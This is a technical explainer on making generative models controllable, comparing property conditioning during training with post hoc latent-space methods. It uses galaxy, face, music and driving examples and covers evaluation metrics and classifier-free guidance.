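# Controlling generative models: conditioning on interpretable properties in training, or disentangling the latent space afterwards

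## The two routes to a controllable generator

A generative model is a neural network that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, molecules or sentences, and then produces new examples of the same kind. By default, it produces whatever its training data make likely. Most users want something narrower, such as a smiling face or a molecule that dissolves in water. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) formalize this problem in *Controllable Data Generation by Deep Learning*. Each object $x$ has properties $c_1, \dots, c_N$, where a property is any named, measurable feature of the object. The user specifies target values for these properties, and the generator should return a new object with those values.

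Developers can make a generator controllable in two ways. They can supply the property values as inputs during training, which gives the model a built-in control. Or they can train the model without those inputs and then search its internal variables for a way to adjust the properties, which gives a post hoc control.

### The model families

A generative model produces its output from internal variables, which form its latent space. Each point in that space is a latent code, a list of numbers usually much shorter than the output it represents. Nearby codes tend to produce similar outputs. Different families of models turn codes into outputs in different ways.

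A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. An encoder turns an image $x$ into a probability distribution over codes $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The left-hand term rewards faithful reconstruction. The right-hand term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the encoder's distribution $q$ differs from a fixed bell-shaped distribution $p(z)$, and training keeps this difference small. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) explains that a plain autoencoder often decodes random codes into nonsense, and that the KL term makes random codes usable. The drawback is that VAE images tend to be blurry.

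A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a discriminator, with no encoder. The generator turns random codes into images, the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones, and the generator improves by fooling the discriminator. GAN images are sharper, but the training is known to be unstable.

Diffusion models, which many text-to-image systems use, learn to remove noise from images. During training, engineers add random noise to real images and the network learns to estimate it. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes noise over many small steps. The starting noise is awkward to use as a latent space, but the network's activations, the numbers its inner layers compute, can be used instead. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports directions for pose, age and smile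 in these activations.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. It has no single code that represents the whole text, so people who want to control it from inside also work on its activations.

### A galaxy generator with two dials

Suppose an astronomer wants a generator of galaxy images with separate controls for size and brightness, so that changing one leaves the other unchanged. Such a generator would help with some measurements of dark energy, which rely on very slight distortions in the shapes of distant galaxies. The algorithms that measure those shapes have biases, which astronomers correct using simulated images in which they know the true distortion. These simulations require many realistic galaxies of specified kinds, and good telescope images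 are scarce.

Ravanbakhsh, Lanusse and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Dark Energy Science with Deep Generative Models of Galaxy Images*, built control into their generator through conditioning, in which the model learns to generate an image given the value of a property. They used 85,000 small images from a Hubble Space Telescope survey and gave their VAE three numbers with each one: the half-light radius (the radius that contains half the galaxy's light), the magnitude (astronomers' scale of brightness) and the redshift (a measure of distance). The decoder receives these numbers $y$ alongside the code $z$, so $z$ only has to encode what $y$ leaves out. To generate a galaxy image, the user chooses $y$ and draws $z$ at random.

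In practice, $z$ may carry information that $y$ already provides. In the simplest version of the model, $z$ stayed correlated with size and brightness, so a random $z$ could contradict the values the user had asked for. The team therefore ruled that version out for conditional generation. A penalty on the correlation between $y$ and $z$ fixed the problem, and an additional network that predicts the distribution of $z$ from $y$ worked even better.

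To test this control, the team paired each real galaxy in a held-out set with a generated one that had the same three input values, then measured both images. Sizes and brightnesses matched without significant bias. This is good evidence that the generator can produce combinations of size and brightness that occur in nature, but weaker evidence that it can control them separately, because the team didn't vary one while holding the other fixed. Astronomers still take this route with newer model families. Yang, Tacchella and Xue (2026), in *Accelerating Redshift-Conditioned Galaxy Image Synthesis with One-step Generative Modeling*, condition diffusion and one-step models on redshift.

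The post hoc route starts from a model trained without size measurements. Howie, Cheng and Baugh (2025), in *Deciphering galaxy images using machine vision*, trained a VAE with 35 latent variables on mock images from a cosmological simulation. On average, 14.5 of the 35 variables correlated strongly with size, measured as half-light radius. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the latent codes. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. After PCA, only about two components correlated strongly with size, and the leading one dominated. That component is a latent direction $n$. To adjust size, one moves a code along it, $z' = z + \alpha n$, where $\alpha$ sets how far the code moves.

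So the astronomer gets a rough control for size. Adjusting it probably changes asymmetry too, because the leading component also showed the strongest correlation with asymmetry. The astronomer gets no control for brightness. Howie and colleagues had rescaled every image to the same range of pixel values, which is sensible for a study of shape but removes most of the information about brightness before the search begins. *Quantitatively rating galaxy simulations against real observations with anomaly detection* (2024) applied PCA to a trained model's codes for real galaxies and did not find a brightness component either. The leading component followed apparent size, and the next followed colour.

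Two terms separate what the astronomer wants from what such a search can deliver. One is disentanglement. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, call a representation disentangled when single latent units respond to changes in single underlying factors and stay relatively unmoved by the others. For the galaxies, that would mean one variable that follows size and ignores brightness, and another that does the reverse. (A group of variables can also share a factor, so long as it carries no other.)

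The other term, domain axis, means a property that experts in a field already use to describe and measure their objects. Half-light radius and magnitude are domain axes in astronomy. A latent space can separate its factors cleanly even if those factors don't match the domain axes. Suppose a model has one variable for a galaxy's total light and another for its surface brightness, the light per unit of area. Together they determine the galaxy's size, so no information is missing. But raising the total light while holding surface brightness fixed makes the galaxy larger. Both variables have a definite meaning, yet neither lets an astronomer change brightness without changing size. A known impossibility theorem shows that, without labels or further assumptions, the data cannot determine which set of axes a model will find.

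### Labels are a separate choice

The two galaxy projects differ in whether they added control during or after training, and in whether they used property labels, which are measured or annotated values attached to the examples. These choices are independent, and researchers have tried all four combinations.

Conditioning is the standard way to use labels during training. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Mirza and Osindero fed the label to both the generator and the discriminator as an extra input and left the adversarial game otherwise unchanged. Some later designs route generation through an added concept layer, which must represent the named properties.

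Training can also push a model to separate factors without labels. The β-VAE multiplies the KL term in the VAE objective by a number β, usually greater than 1, which restricts how much information the latent variables can carry. Burgess and colleagues showed the effect on images of a blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latent variables, while a model with β set to 150 used two. Raising β usually makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate. *pop-cosmos* (2026) uses a β-VAE to compress galaxy spectra into five latent variables, and reports that without the KL term each variable encodes a mixture of physical properties.

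Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, did something similar for GANs. They set aside a few of the generator's random inputs as a code and rewarded high mutual information between the code and the image, which roughly means that the code can be worked out from the image alone. On handwritten digits, the values of a ten-value code came to largely match the ten digits. Once a person had worked out which value went with which digit, the code could be used to classify the digits with a 5% error rate. In an ordinary GAN, the same code had no clear meaning.

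Labels can also be used after training. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, generated 500,000 faces from a trained GAN and had a separate network, trained on annotated photographs, score them for attributes such as smiling and age. They then looked for a flat boundary in latent space that separates smiling from unsmiling faces. Moving a face's latent code perpendicular to this boundary makes the face smile more or less. *From Images to Physics* (2025) describes a version for galaxies that uses linear regression to pick the three latent variables most closely related to a physical quantity, then changes those three.

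Howie and colleagues used the remaining combination, no labels and a finished model. In the best-known example, *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) applied PCA inside large image GANs, looked at how each component changed the pictures, and named the useful ones by hand.

| Timing | With property labels | Without property labels |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Conditional models (*Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*; for galaxies, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues) | Disentangling objectives: β-VAE (Burgess and colleagues; for galaxies, *pop-cosmos*) and InfoGAN (Chen and colleagues) |
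| After training | Classifiers or regressions fitted to a finished model's codes (Shen and colleagues; for galaxies, *From Images to Physics*) | Principal components of the latent space (Härkönen and colleagues; for galaxies, Howie and colleagues) |

Many comparisons in this literature are between a method that uses labels during training and one applied after training without labels. If the method used during training performs better, the advantage may be due entirely to the labels rather than the timing.

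Leung, Yan and Yin (2025), in *A Generative Model for Disentangling Galaxy Photometric Parameters*, trained an autoencoder with 64 latent variables on simulated galaxies, using labels to tie one variable to total light and another to half-light radius. Each variable accounted for more than 70% of the variance in its property ($R^2$ of 0.775 and 0.722). The best single principal component of the same images accounted for almost none, and all 64 components together reached only 0.467 and 0.137. Labels were only one difference between the methods, since the autoencoder is also nonlinear, unlike PCA. PCA also ran on the raw images rather than a trained model's latent space, and the simulated galaxies could sit anywhere in the frame, which probably hurts a pixel-by-pixel method badly. The result shows that a neural network trained with labels beat PCA on pixels, but it provides little evidence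 about whether to build in control during training or add it afterwards.

A fairer test of timing compares methods with the same level of supervision. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021) did this without labels in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, comparing directions extracted from finished GANs with models trained to disentangle. The post hoc results were about on par, but timing was not the only difference, since many of the models trained to disentangle were VAEs.

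### What hangs on the choice

The most obvious consideration is how much training each route requires. A conditional model controls only the properties it was trained on, and adding one normally means training again. That is a minor nuisance for a small galaxy VAE but can be prohibitive for a large general model. Härkönen and colleagues say that training a model like BigGAN, a large image generator of the time, is beyond the reach of nearly all potential researchers and users. Label-free training has a similar problem because, as Khrulkov and colleagues point out, every trial value of a setting such as β requires another full training run, and without labels it is hard to tell which run came out best.

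Conditioning in training gives users direct control only over the properties chosen as inputs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not include ellipticity. Their model still produced a broadly realistic spread of ellipticities, slightly too elongated on the whole, but users had no direct way to ask for a rounder galaxy. Label-free methods can find controls that nobody chose in advance. InfoGAN learned one that smoothly changes a face from wide to narrow, a variation nobody had labelled in that dataset, and Härkönen and colleagues found many edits that no earlier work had shown.

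It is harder to tell whether a control changes only the property it is named after. When people name a direction after looking at a few images, the name describes only the changes they noticed. One GANSpace direction makes a car more "sporty" but also tends to put it on an open road, plausibly because advertisements often show sports cars that way. Using labels after training does not solve this problem. In *From Images to Physics*, increasing redshift makes the galaxy smaller as well as more distant, which is astronomically reasonable but a problem for anyone who wants to hold apparent size fixed.

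A control built in during training is named after a measured property, but the output may still miss the requested value. *Deep Generative Models for Galaxy Image Simulations* (2020) describes a generator conditioned on magnitude, size and redshift whose galaxies differed from real ones by only 1% in mean size. For individual galaxies, though, the paper calls the conditioning "not extremely precise" and suggests setting the size and brightness afterwards with ordinary image-simulation software.

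## Choosing the properties and measuring control

Whether a generator "controls size" can therefore depend on whether the test uses averages or individual galaxies, and a developer who picks the test after seeing the results can usually find a flattering one. So the first step in any project, with either approach, is to list the properties, decide how to measure each one in an output, and commit to the tests.

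In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) illustrate how much the choice of test matters. They trained more than 14,000 models with label-free disentangling methods, then used a disentanglement score to choose among training settings. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly picked one 81.9% of the time on the same score and dataset with a new random seed. On a different score, the figure fell to 62.1%.

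### Writing down the properties

Each property needs a measuring rule $m$, a procedure that takes an output $x$ and returns a value $m(x)$. Astronomers already have software that measures half-light radius. For smiling, the rule might be a classifier or a panel of human raters. A property like "sporty" has no established rule, so someone has to define one.

The rule also settles which version of a property the developer means. *Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) gives the example of digital colour, which can be described by red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and brightness. A test based on hue will give a low score to a good control for the amount of red.

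The list of properties should include those that ought to stay fixed, because side effects can only be measured on listed properties. It should also state when a measurement counts as failed, such as when a melody fits no known scale.

In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) chose twelve properties to measure in a VAE that generates highway manoeuvres for testing driver-assistance systems. These include a vehicle's sideways position and speed at the start and end of the manoeuvre, and the acceleration and duration of each of its three phases. They then trained probes, small models that predict a property from the latent code. Linear probes recovered the positions and speeds almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 0.94) but did little better than chance on the durations. Their explanation is that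 the latent variables follow the continuous motion, while the division into three phases comes from the measuring rule. An engineer may still want to control the durations, and should find out early that this will be difficult.

### Steerability and accuracy

Steerability is the share of attempted changes after which the output shows the requested property:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[m(x'_i) = t_i\big],$$

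where $x'_i$ is the output after the change and $t_i$ is the requested value. If a developer asks for a smile in 200 faces and 150 of them end up smiling, $S$ is 0.75. That sounds respectable, but if 120 were smiling beforehand, the control may have added only 30. It is better to start from faces that don't smile. The same count works for text, with a topic in place of the smile.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, use the word more broadly, for how well people can steer a model towards the best output it can produce. Let $r$ be a score for how well an output meets the user's goal, $r^*_X$ the best score that any conceivable output could get, $r^*_S$ the best score within the model's range, and $r(h)$ the score of what the user actually obtains. Then

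$$r^*_X - r(h) = \underbrace{(r^*_X - r^*_S)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_S - r(h))}_{\text{steerability gap}}.$$

The split matters because steerability alone is easy to achieve. For example, a model that can produce only one image has no steerability gap but is almost useless.

To measure the steerability gap by itself, the team sampled an image from a text-to-image model and asked people to reproduce it by prompting the same model. Other people then rated the attempts. Because the target came from the model, the model could always produce it. Across ten models, raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. These results are for written prompts, but a developer can test a latent control the same way, by taking the targets from the model's own outputs.

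For a continuous property, a yes-or-no count discards most of the information. The natural measure is the error $e_i = m(x_i) - t_i$, reported as both a mean and a spread. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean, so the mean can be small even when individual errors are large. Correlation between requested and delivered values can't replace the error, because a control that makes every galaxy twice the requested size still has a perfect correlation.

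A post hoc control usually has no units, so researchers have to measure how much a given movement changes the property. Mammen and colleagues varied one latent variable at a time, from three standard deviations below the training mean to three above, and measured the decoded manoeuvres. Four of the ten variables had a consistent effect on some property, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.87. The other six had correlations of at most 0.39.

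Even the four good controls did not produce proportional responses. Across all manoeuvres, a fourth-degree polynomial accounted for only 34% to 77% of the variation in the response. Simpler curves were enough within a single type of manoeuvre, but they differed between types. An engineer could therefore control this model, but would need a separate calibration for each type of manoeuvre.

### Side effects

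A side effect is a change in some other property when a user moves one control. The usual way to record side effects is a matrix with a row for each control and a column for each property. Pati and Lerch (2021), in *Is Disentanglement enough?*, fill theirs by moving control $m$ to six settings and counting how often property $n$ differs from its original value:

$$A(m,n) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \mathbf{1}\big[a_n(z^m_i) \neq a_n(z)\big].$$

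Here $z$ is the original code, $z^m_i$ is the code at setting $i$, and $a_n$ is the value of property $n$ in the decoded output. The counts are averaged over many examples, and each row is rescaled so that its largest entry is 1. Ideally, the diagonal entries are all 1 and the rest are close to 0.

The matrix treats slight and drastic changes alike, so for continuous properties it should record the size of the change instead, perhaps in standard deviations. Rescaling also hides weak controls. If a control changes its own property in only one setting out of six and changes nothing else, its row looks perfect. Because a control that does nothing also has no side effects, this measure should always appear with steerability.

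For the same purpose, Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, swap the latent variables assigned to one factor between two examples and decode the results. A trained classifier or a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then checks whether this factor changed and the others did not. They leave time series out of this test because it is hard to say what a weather record should look like after its month is swapped.

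A similar difficulty arises with the redshift control that also shrinks the galaxy. The developer has to decide beforehand which linked changes to allow.

### Output quality

Pushing a control too far can spoil the output. For images, the standard quality measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) describes the computation. One passes a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception-V3, a classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, and records 2,048 numbers per image from a late layer. One then fits a multivariate Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions) to each set and takes the distance between the two. With means $m, m_w$ and covariance matrices $C, C_w$, the formula in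 *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\big).$$

Lower is better. Since only means and covariances enter the formula, two very different sets of images can have an FID near zero.

Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, exploited this by starting from noise and optimizing 512 images only to match the mean and covariance of real ones. The results still look like noise, yet their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs. The real photographs score so badly partly because the sample is small. In another of Chen's experiments, the FID between two sets of real images fell from 24.3 with 2,000 images per set to 1.99 with 25,000, so FIDs from different sample sizes are not comparable.

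FID can also get worse as image quality improves, even for ordinary generators. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 using between 15 and 50 denoising steps. More steps generally produced better images, according to a model used as a proxy for perceived quality. FID improved along with quality when measured against two datasets of faces, but got worse when measured against three more varied datasets. There, it followed the diversity of the images more closely than their fidelity.

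FID can also get worse because a control works. If half of the reference faces smile, a control that makes every generated face smile moves the generated set away from the reference set. A fair test would compare the generated faces with real smiling faces. Outside photography, domain-specific checks are often more useful. For example, Mammen and colleagues test whether a real vehicle could drive each generated trajectory, using limits on tyre friction, sideways acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).

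### Disentanglement scores

Unlike the tests so far, which examine outputs, disentanglement scores compare the latent codes of labelled examples with the examples' properties. Once the labels exist, the scores take little compute, and much of the literature reports them instead of testing outputs.

The mutual information gap (MIG) measures whether each property has one latent variable to itself. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced it. For $K$ properties $v_k$ and latent variables $z_j$,

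$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j(k)};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j(k)} I(z_j;v_k)\Big).$$

$H(v_k)$ is the entropy of the property $v_k$, which measures the uncertainty about its value in bits. The mutual information $I(z_j;v_k)$ is how much knowing $z_j$ reduces that uncertainty, and $j(k)$ is the index of the latent variable that reduces it most.

Suppose a property has four equally common values, so its entropy is 2 bits. If the most informative latent variable carries 1.2 bits about the property and the second most informative carries 0.2, the gap score for the property is $(1.2 - 0.2)/2 = 0.5$. If the second variable also carried 1.2 bits, the score would be 0.

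Suppose the leading variable also carries 1.2 bits about a second property. Moving it would change both properties, but the score for the original property would still be 0.5. As Locatello and colleagues point out, MIG penalizes a property spread over several variables but not a variable shared by several properties. *FAVAE* (2019) describes an extreme case on simple data, in which all the factors collapse into a single latent variable and MIG becomes large.

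DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, keeps these failures apart. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out the formulas. One trains a probe to predict each of $K$ properties from $L$ latent variables and records $R_{ij}$, the relative importance of variable $i$ for predicting property $j$, scaled so that the importances for each property add up to 1. With $P_{ij} = R_{ij}/\sum_k R_{ik}$,

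$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}.$$

$D_i$ is 1 when variable $i$ matters for only one property, and 0 when it matters equally for all of them. $C_j$ is 1 when a single variable is enough to predict property $j$. The overall $D$ is an average of the $D_i$ weighted by each variable's total importance, and the overall $C$ is a plain average. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error. If there are two properties and two variables, and each variable supplies 90% of the importance for its own property and 10% for the other, both $D$ and $C$ are about 0.53.

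Disentanglement scores can rank the same models in opposite orders. Locatello and colleagues show two models of simple 3D scenes that look about equally disentangled when one changes each latent variable in turn. The first has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while the second has 0.33 and 0.94.

A low score does not rule out control. Eastwood and colleagues describe a latent space in which every variable is a linear mixture containing equal information about every property. Its $D$ is 0, the worst possible, yet a linear probe recovers all the properties perfectly. Anyone with labels could solve for the direction that changes one property and leaves the rest unchanged. The team therefore adds a score called explicitness, which measures how simple a probe can be and still extract the information. Explicitness is probably the more relevant score for post hoc control with labels.

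### Why a good score can go with poor control

Disentanglement scores for a VAE evaluate the encoder, but a user who moves a control relies on the decoder, which often has to produce an output from a code unlike that of any training example. Pati and Lerch tested how much this difference between evaluation and use matters.

They used dMelodies, a synthetic dataset of two-bar melodies with nine properties: the tonic (home note), the octave, the scale, the rhythm of each bar, and whether the notes of each of four chords run up or down. It suits the purpose because an algorithm built the melodies from these properties, and the same properties can be read off a generated melody. The study compared three VAE methods that use labels to tie each property to its own latent variable. Each adds a penalty to the usual objective, $L = L_{\mathrm{VAE}} + \gamma L_{\mathrm{reg}}$:

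- I-VAE attaches a linear classifier to each reserved variable.
- S2-VAE pushes the variable to match the property's value.
- AR-VAE uses a penalty that depends on the other examples in the training batch.

A β-VAE trained without labels served as the baseline. Pati and Lerch trained three models with different random seeds for every setting.

The three labelled methods performed about equally well by the usual standards. All three beat the β-VAE by similar margins on MIG and two related scores, and each reconstructed melodies with more than 90% accuracy.

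The three methods were not equally good at control. The two authors moved each reserved variable through six settings for 1,024 test melodies and filled in the side-effect matrix. AR-VAE changed unintended properties noticeably more often than I-VAE and S2-VAE did. All three methods had trouble controlling scale. In one slice through AR-VAE's latent space, moving the variable reserved for scale did not change the scale at all. I-VAE had few side effects but behaved unpredictably. One slice through its latent space contained only 5 of the 28 possible rhythms, in a different order from the one in the encoder's codes.

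Pati and Lerch attribute much of this to holes, regions of latent space where the decoder produces melodies with no valid value for a property, such as a tune in none of the dataset's three scales. When they decoded 10,000 points per model, the share with valid values, averaged over the properties, was 0.544 for S2-VAE, 0.448 for I-VAE and 0.244 for AR-VAE. AR-VAE also had the worst side effects, which fits this explanation, although three methods are too few to establish it. Holes may be less of a problem for photographs than for melodies, which are discrete, because an image decoder can blend between values.

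In music models, the name given to a part of the latent space can be misleading. *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation* (Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues, 2026) examined three audio models that divide their latent variables into a "timbre" part and a "structure" part without using labels. In one model, a probe classified chords more accurately, by 31 percentage points, when it was given the timbre part as well as the structure part, so the timbre part contained a good deal of information about harmony. The timbre parts of all three models also contained information about tempo. The study did not test generated audio, so it doesn't show how the decoders respond to these parts.

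Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues repeat the common view that disentanglement is necessary but not sufficient for control. The melody study supports the claim that it is not sufficient, but calling it necessary seems too strong, because a user with labels could control the linear mixture described above perfectly well.

The driving study by Mammen and colleagues is more encouraging. They ran their sweeps because a decoder might not use information that a probe can read, and found that the variables that best predicted position and speed also changed them. A variable that predicts a property can therefore also control it, but only a test on outputs can establish that it does.

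### A test protocol

The steps below apply to both routes. The developer should settle them before training a model or searching one.

1. Measure outputs with a model that had no part in building the control. If a classifier helped to train the generator or find the direction, the control may have picked up that classifier's mistakes, and the same classifier would score them as successes. Check the measuring model on real labelled examples too, since its own errors limit what it can detect.

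2. Sweep the control over its whole range, and record the target property, the other listed properties and the output quality at every step. Endpoints are not enough. *Controlla* (2026), which proposes an image-editing method, makes this point about a rival editor that tied with it on how well the final image matched the text, a measure that leaves out the images along the way.

3. Request rare combinations of properties, such as a large but faint galaxy. In the driving study, 98.3% of real leftward "cut-through" manoeuvres, in which a vehicle crosses several lanes at once, stayed within the limit on jerk, but only 76.6% of generated ones did. Mammen and colleagues put this down partly to the rarity of cut-throughs in the training data. Rarity can't be the whole story, because the rightward version held up much better.

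4. Train the model several times with different random seeds. Locatello and colleagues found that the method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59% of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average, and they attribute the rest to the seed. Where retraining is too expensive, repeat at least the search for the control on fresh samples.

5. Show people pairs of outputs from before and after a change, without naming the control, and ask them to describe everything that differs. The raters should not be the people who built or operated the control. This is the step most likely to catch a change that nobody thought to list, such as the open road behind GANSpace's "sporty" car.

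## Building the controls in during training

To build in a control, a developer must give the generator the property's value as an extra input and make sure that the output depends on that value. The second step is harder because the same information can often reach the output by another path.

### The property as an input

A conditional VAE gives the property value $y$ to the decoder, and usually to the encoder as well. Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018), in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*, write the objective, which training maximises, as

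$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,y)}[\log p(x|z,y)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

This is the ordinary VAE objective with $y$ added. To edit a photograph, the user encodes it with its true $y$, changes $y$ and decodes.

The formula does not force the decoder to use $y$. The photograph already shows whether the person is smiling, so the encoder can record the smile in $z$. Only the KL term discourages this, because it penalizes information in $z$ but not in $y$. The penalty is small for a property that takes few bits to describe, and it disappears if the developer drops the KL term.

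A conditional GAN works differently, because its discriminator $D$ also receives the property:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}[\log D(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z,y}[\log(1 - D(G(z,y),y))].$$

The discriminator's output $D(x,y)$ is the estimated probability that image $x$ is real, given its label $y$. Real images labeled "smiling" show smiling faces, so the discriminator can easily reject a generated frown with that label. If the generator $G$ received the label but the discriminator did not, $G$ could ignore it without penalty. Even with the label, the discriminator penalizes only the mismatches it can detect, and it may miss those involving subtle properties.

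Diffusion models take the property as an extra input to the denoising network. Language models can take it as a control token placed before the text.

### Classifier-free guidance

Diffusion models usually amplify the condition's effect during generation, and the standard method is classifier-free guidance. *Generative Models* (2026) lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the systems that adopted it.

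The method works on scores. The score of a distribution at a point $x$ is the gradient $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which points towards more probable images. A denoising network estimates it, up to a known factor, whenever it estimates the noise in an image. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to estimate two scores. During training they replace the condition with a blank at random, so the network learns a conditional score $s_c$ and an unconditional score $s_u$. At each generation step they run the network twice and combine the results:

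$$s = s_u + w\,(s_c - s_u).$$

With $w = 0$ the condition has no effect, and with $w = 1$ the model samples from its ordinary conditional distribution. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference that the condition makes. (Ho and Salimans start their scale at 0 for ordinary conditional sampling, so their weights are lower by one. The figures below use the formula above.)

By Bayes' rule, $s_c - s_u$ equals $\nabla_x \log p(c|x)$, the direction that changes the image to show the condition $c$ more clearly. An earlier method took this gradient from a separate classifier trained on noisy images. Ho and Salimans, whose method uses no separate classifier, objected that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, a change designed to fool a classifier. They argued that the resulting images might score well on classifier-based measures without being better.

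Dropping the condition from 10% or 20% of training examples worked about equally well, and 50% was worse. On 128 × 128 ImageNet images, raising $w$ from 1 to 1.3 improved FID from 7.27 to 2.43. At $w = 5$, FID worsened to 21.53, while the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier confidently assigns each image to one class, rose to 421 from 82 at $w = 1$. Strong guidance therefore made the class much easier to recognise and the images less varied. The colours also became saturated.

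Guidance can only amplify a difference between $s_c$ and $s_u$ that training has created. If the network's output doesn't depend on the condition, $s_c$ and $s_u$ are equal, and changing $w$ has no effect.

### A worked case of overshoot

A user who asks for a class such as "malamute" may want an exaggerated example, but exaggerating a measured property is an error. A one-dimensional case shows how large the error is.

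Let $x$ be a galaxy's size on a standardised scale. Across all galaxies $x$ follows $N(0,2)$, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2. Among galaxies that fit the request it follows $N(1,1)$, so the requested value is 1. The two scores are

$$s_u = -\frac{x}{2}, \qquad s_c = 1 - x.$$

With $w = 3$,

$$s = -\frac{x}{2} + 3\left(1 - x + \frac{x}{2}\right) = 3 - 2x.$$

This score is zero at $x = 1.5$, so the most probable size is 1.5 instead of 1. It is the score of $N(1.5, 0.5)$, which has half the variance of the conditional distribution. For a general $w$, the mean is $2w/(w+1)$ and the variance is $2/(w+1)$, so the mean equals the requested value only when $w = 1$.

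This calculation is for a single noise level, that of clean data. A diffusion model applies guidance at every noise level on the way from pure noise to an image, and the effects accumulate. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, point out that at each fixed noise level the guided score is exactly the score of the product distribution $p(x|c)^w p(x)^{1-w}$, with both densities noised to that level. But a complete deterministic run generally ends in a different distribution, for which they derive a formula. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) had already shown that guidance does not sample from the product of the clean distributions.

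In the galaxy example the full run can be solved by hand. Let $a$ be the weight of the signal, rising from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean data, with the noise scaled by $\sqrt{1-a^2}$. The noised conditional distribution is then $N(a,1)$ and the unconditional one is $N(0,1+a^2)$. With exact scores, the deterministic sampler follows $dx/da = (x+s)/a$, which for $w=3$ becomes

$$\frac{dx}{da} = 3 - \frac{2ax}{1+a^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_{\text{final}} = 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_{\text{start}}.$$

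The starting noise has mean 0 and variance 1, so the generated sizes have mean 2 and variance 0.25. The actual overshoot is twice the estimate from the single noise level.

Similar effects appear in large image models. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, analyse a condition that covers several clusters of images. In their model, guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the unconditional mean by $w$ and concentrates samples around the sample that zero starting noise would produce. In pretrained image generators, they find exaggerated features and limited concentration of this kind.

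Jiang and Ma's remedy is to vary $w$ over the run, which reduced saturation in three versions of Stable Diffusion. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) lists others that rescale the guided prediction or correct its mean, but they all still require someone to choose $w$ by hand. A developer who needs calibrated sizes should start at $w = 1$, raise it only if the control is too weak, and plot the delivered values against the requested ones at each setting.

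### Keeping the property out of the rest of the code

Guidance cannot fix a decoder that takes the property from $z$. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in a face editor. Its encoder $E$ compresses a photograph $x$ into a code of 2,048 numbers, and its decoder receives this code together with attributes $y$ such as glasses or a smile. They report that without a further constraint the decoder learns to ignore the attributes, so changing $y$ has no effect. This is unsurprising, since the autoencoder has no KL term and the code can hold the attributes without penalty.

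They therefore trained a discriminator to predict the attributes from the code, and trained the encoder to make it fail. For binary attributes the encoder and decoder minimise

$$\|D(E(x),y)-x\|^2 - \lambda \log P(1-y\,|\,E(x)),$$

where $D$ is now the decoder and $P$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to an attribute vector. The second term falls when the discriminator favours the wrong attributes. If the code really contains no trace of the smile, the decoder can rebuild the smile only by using $y$.

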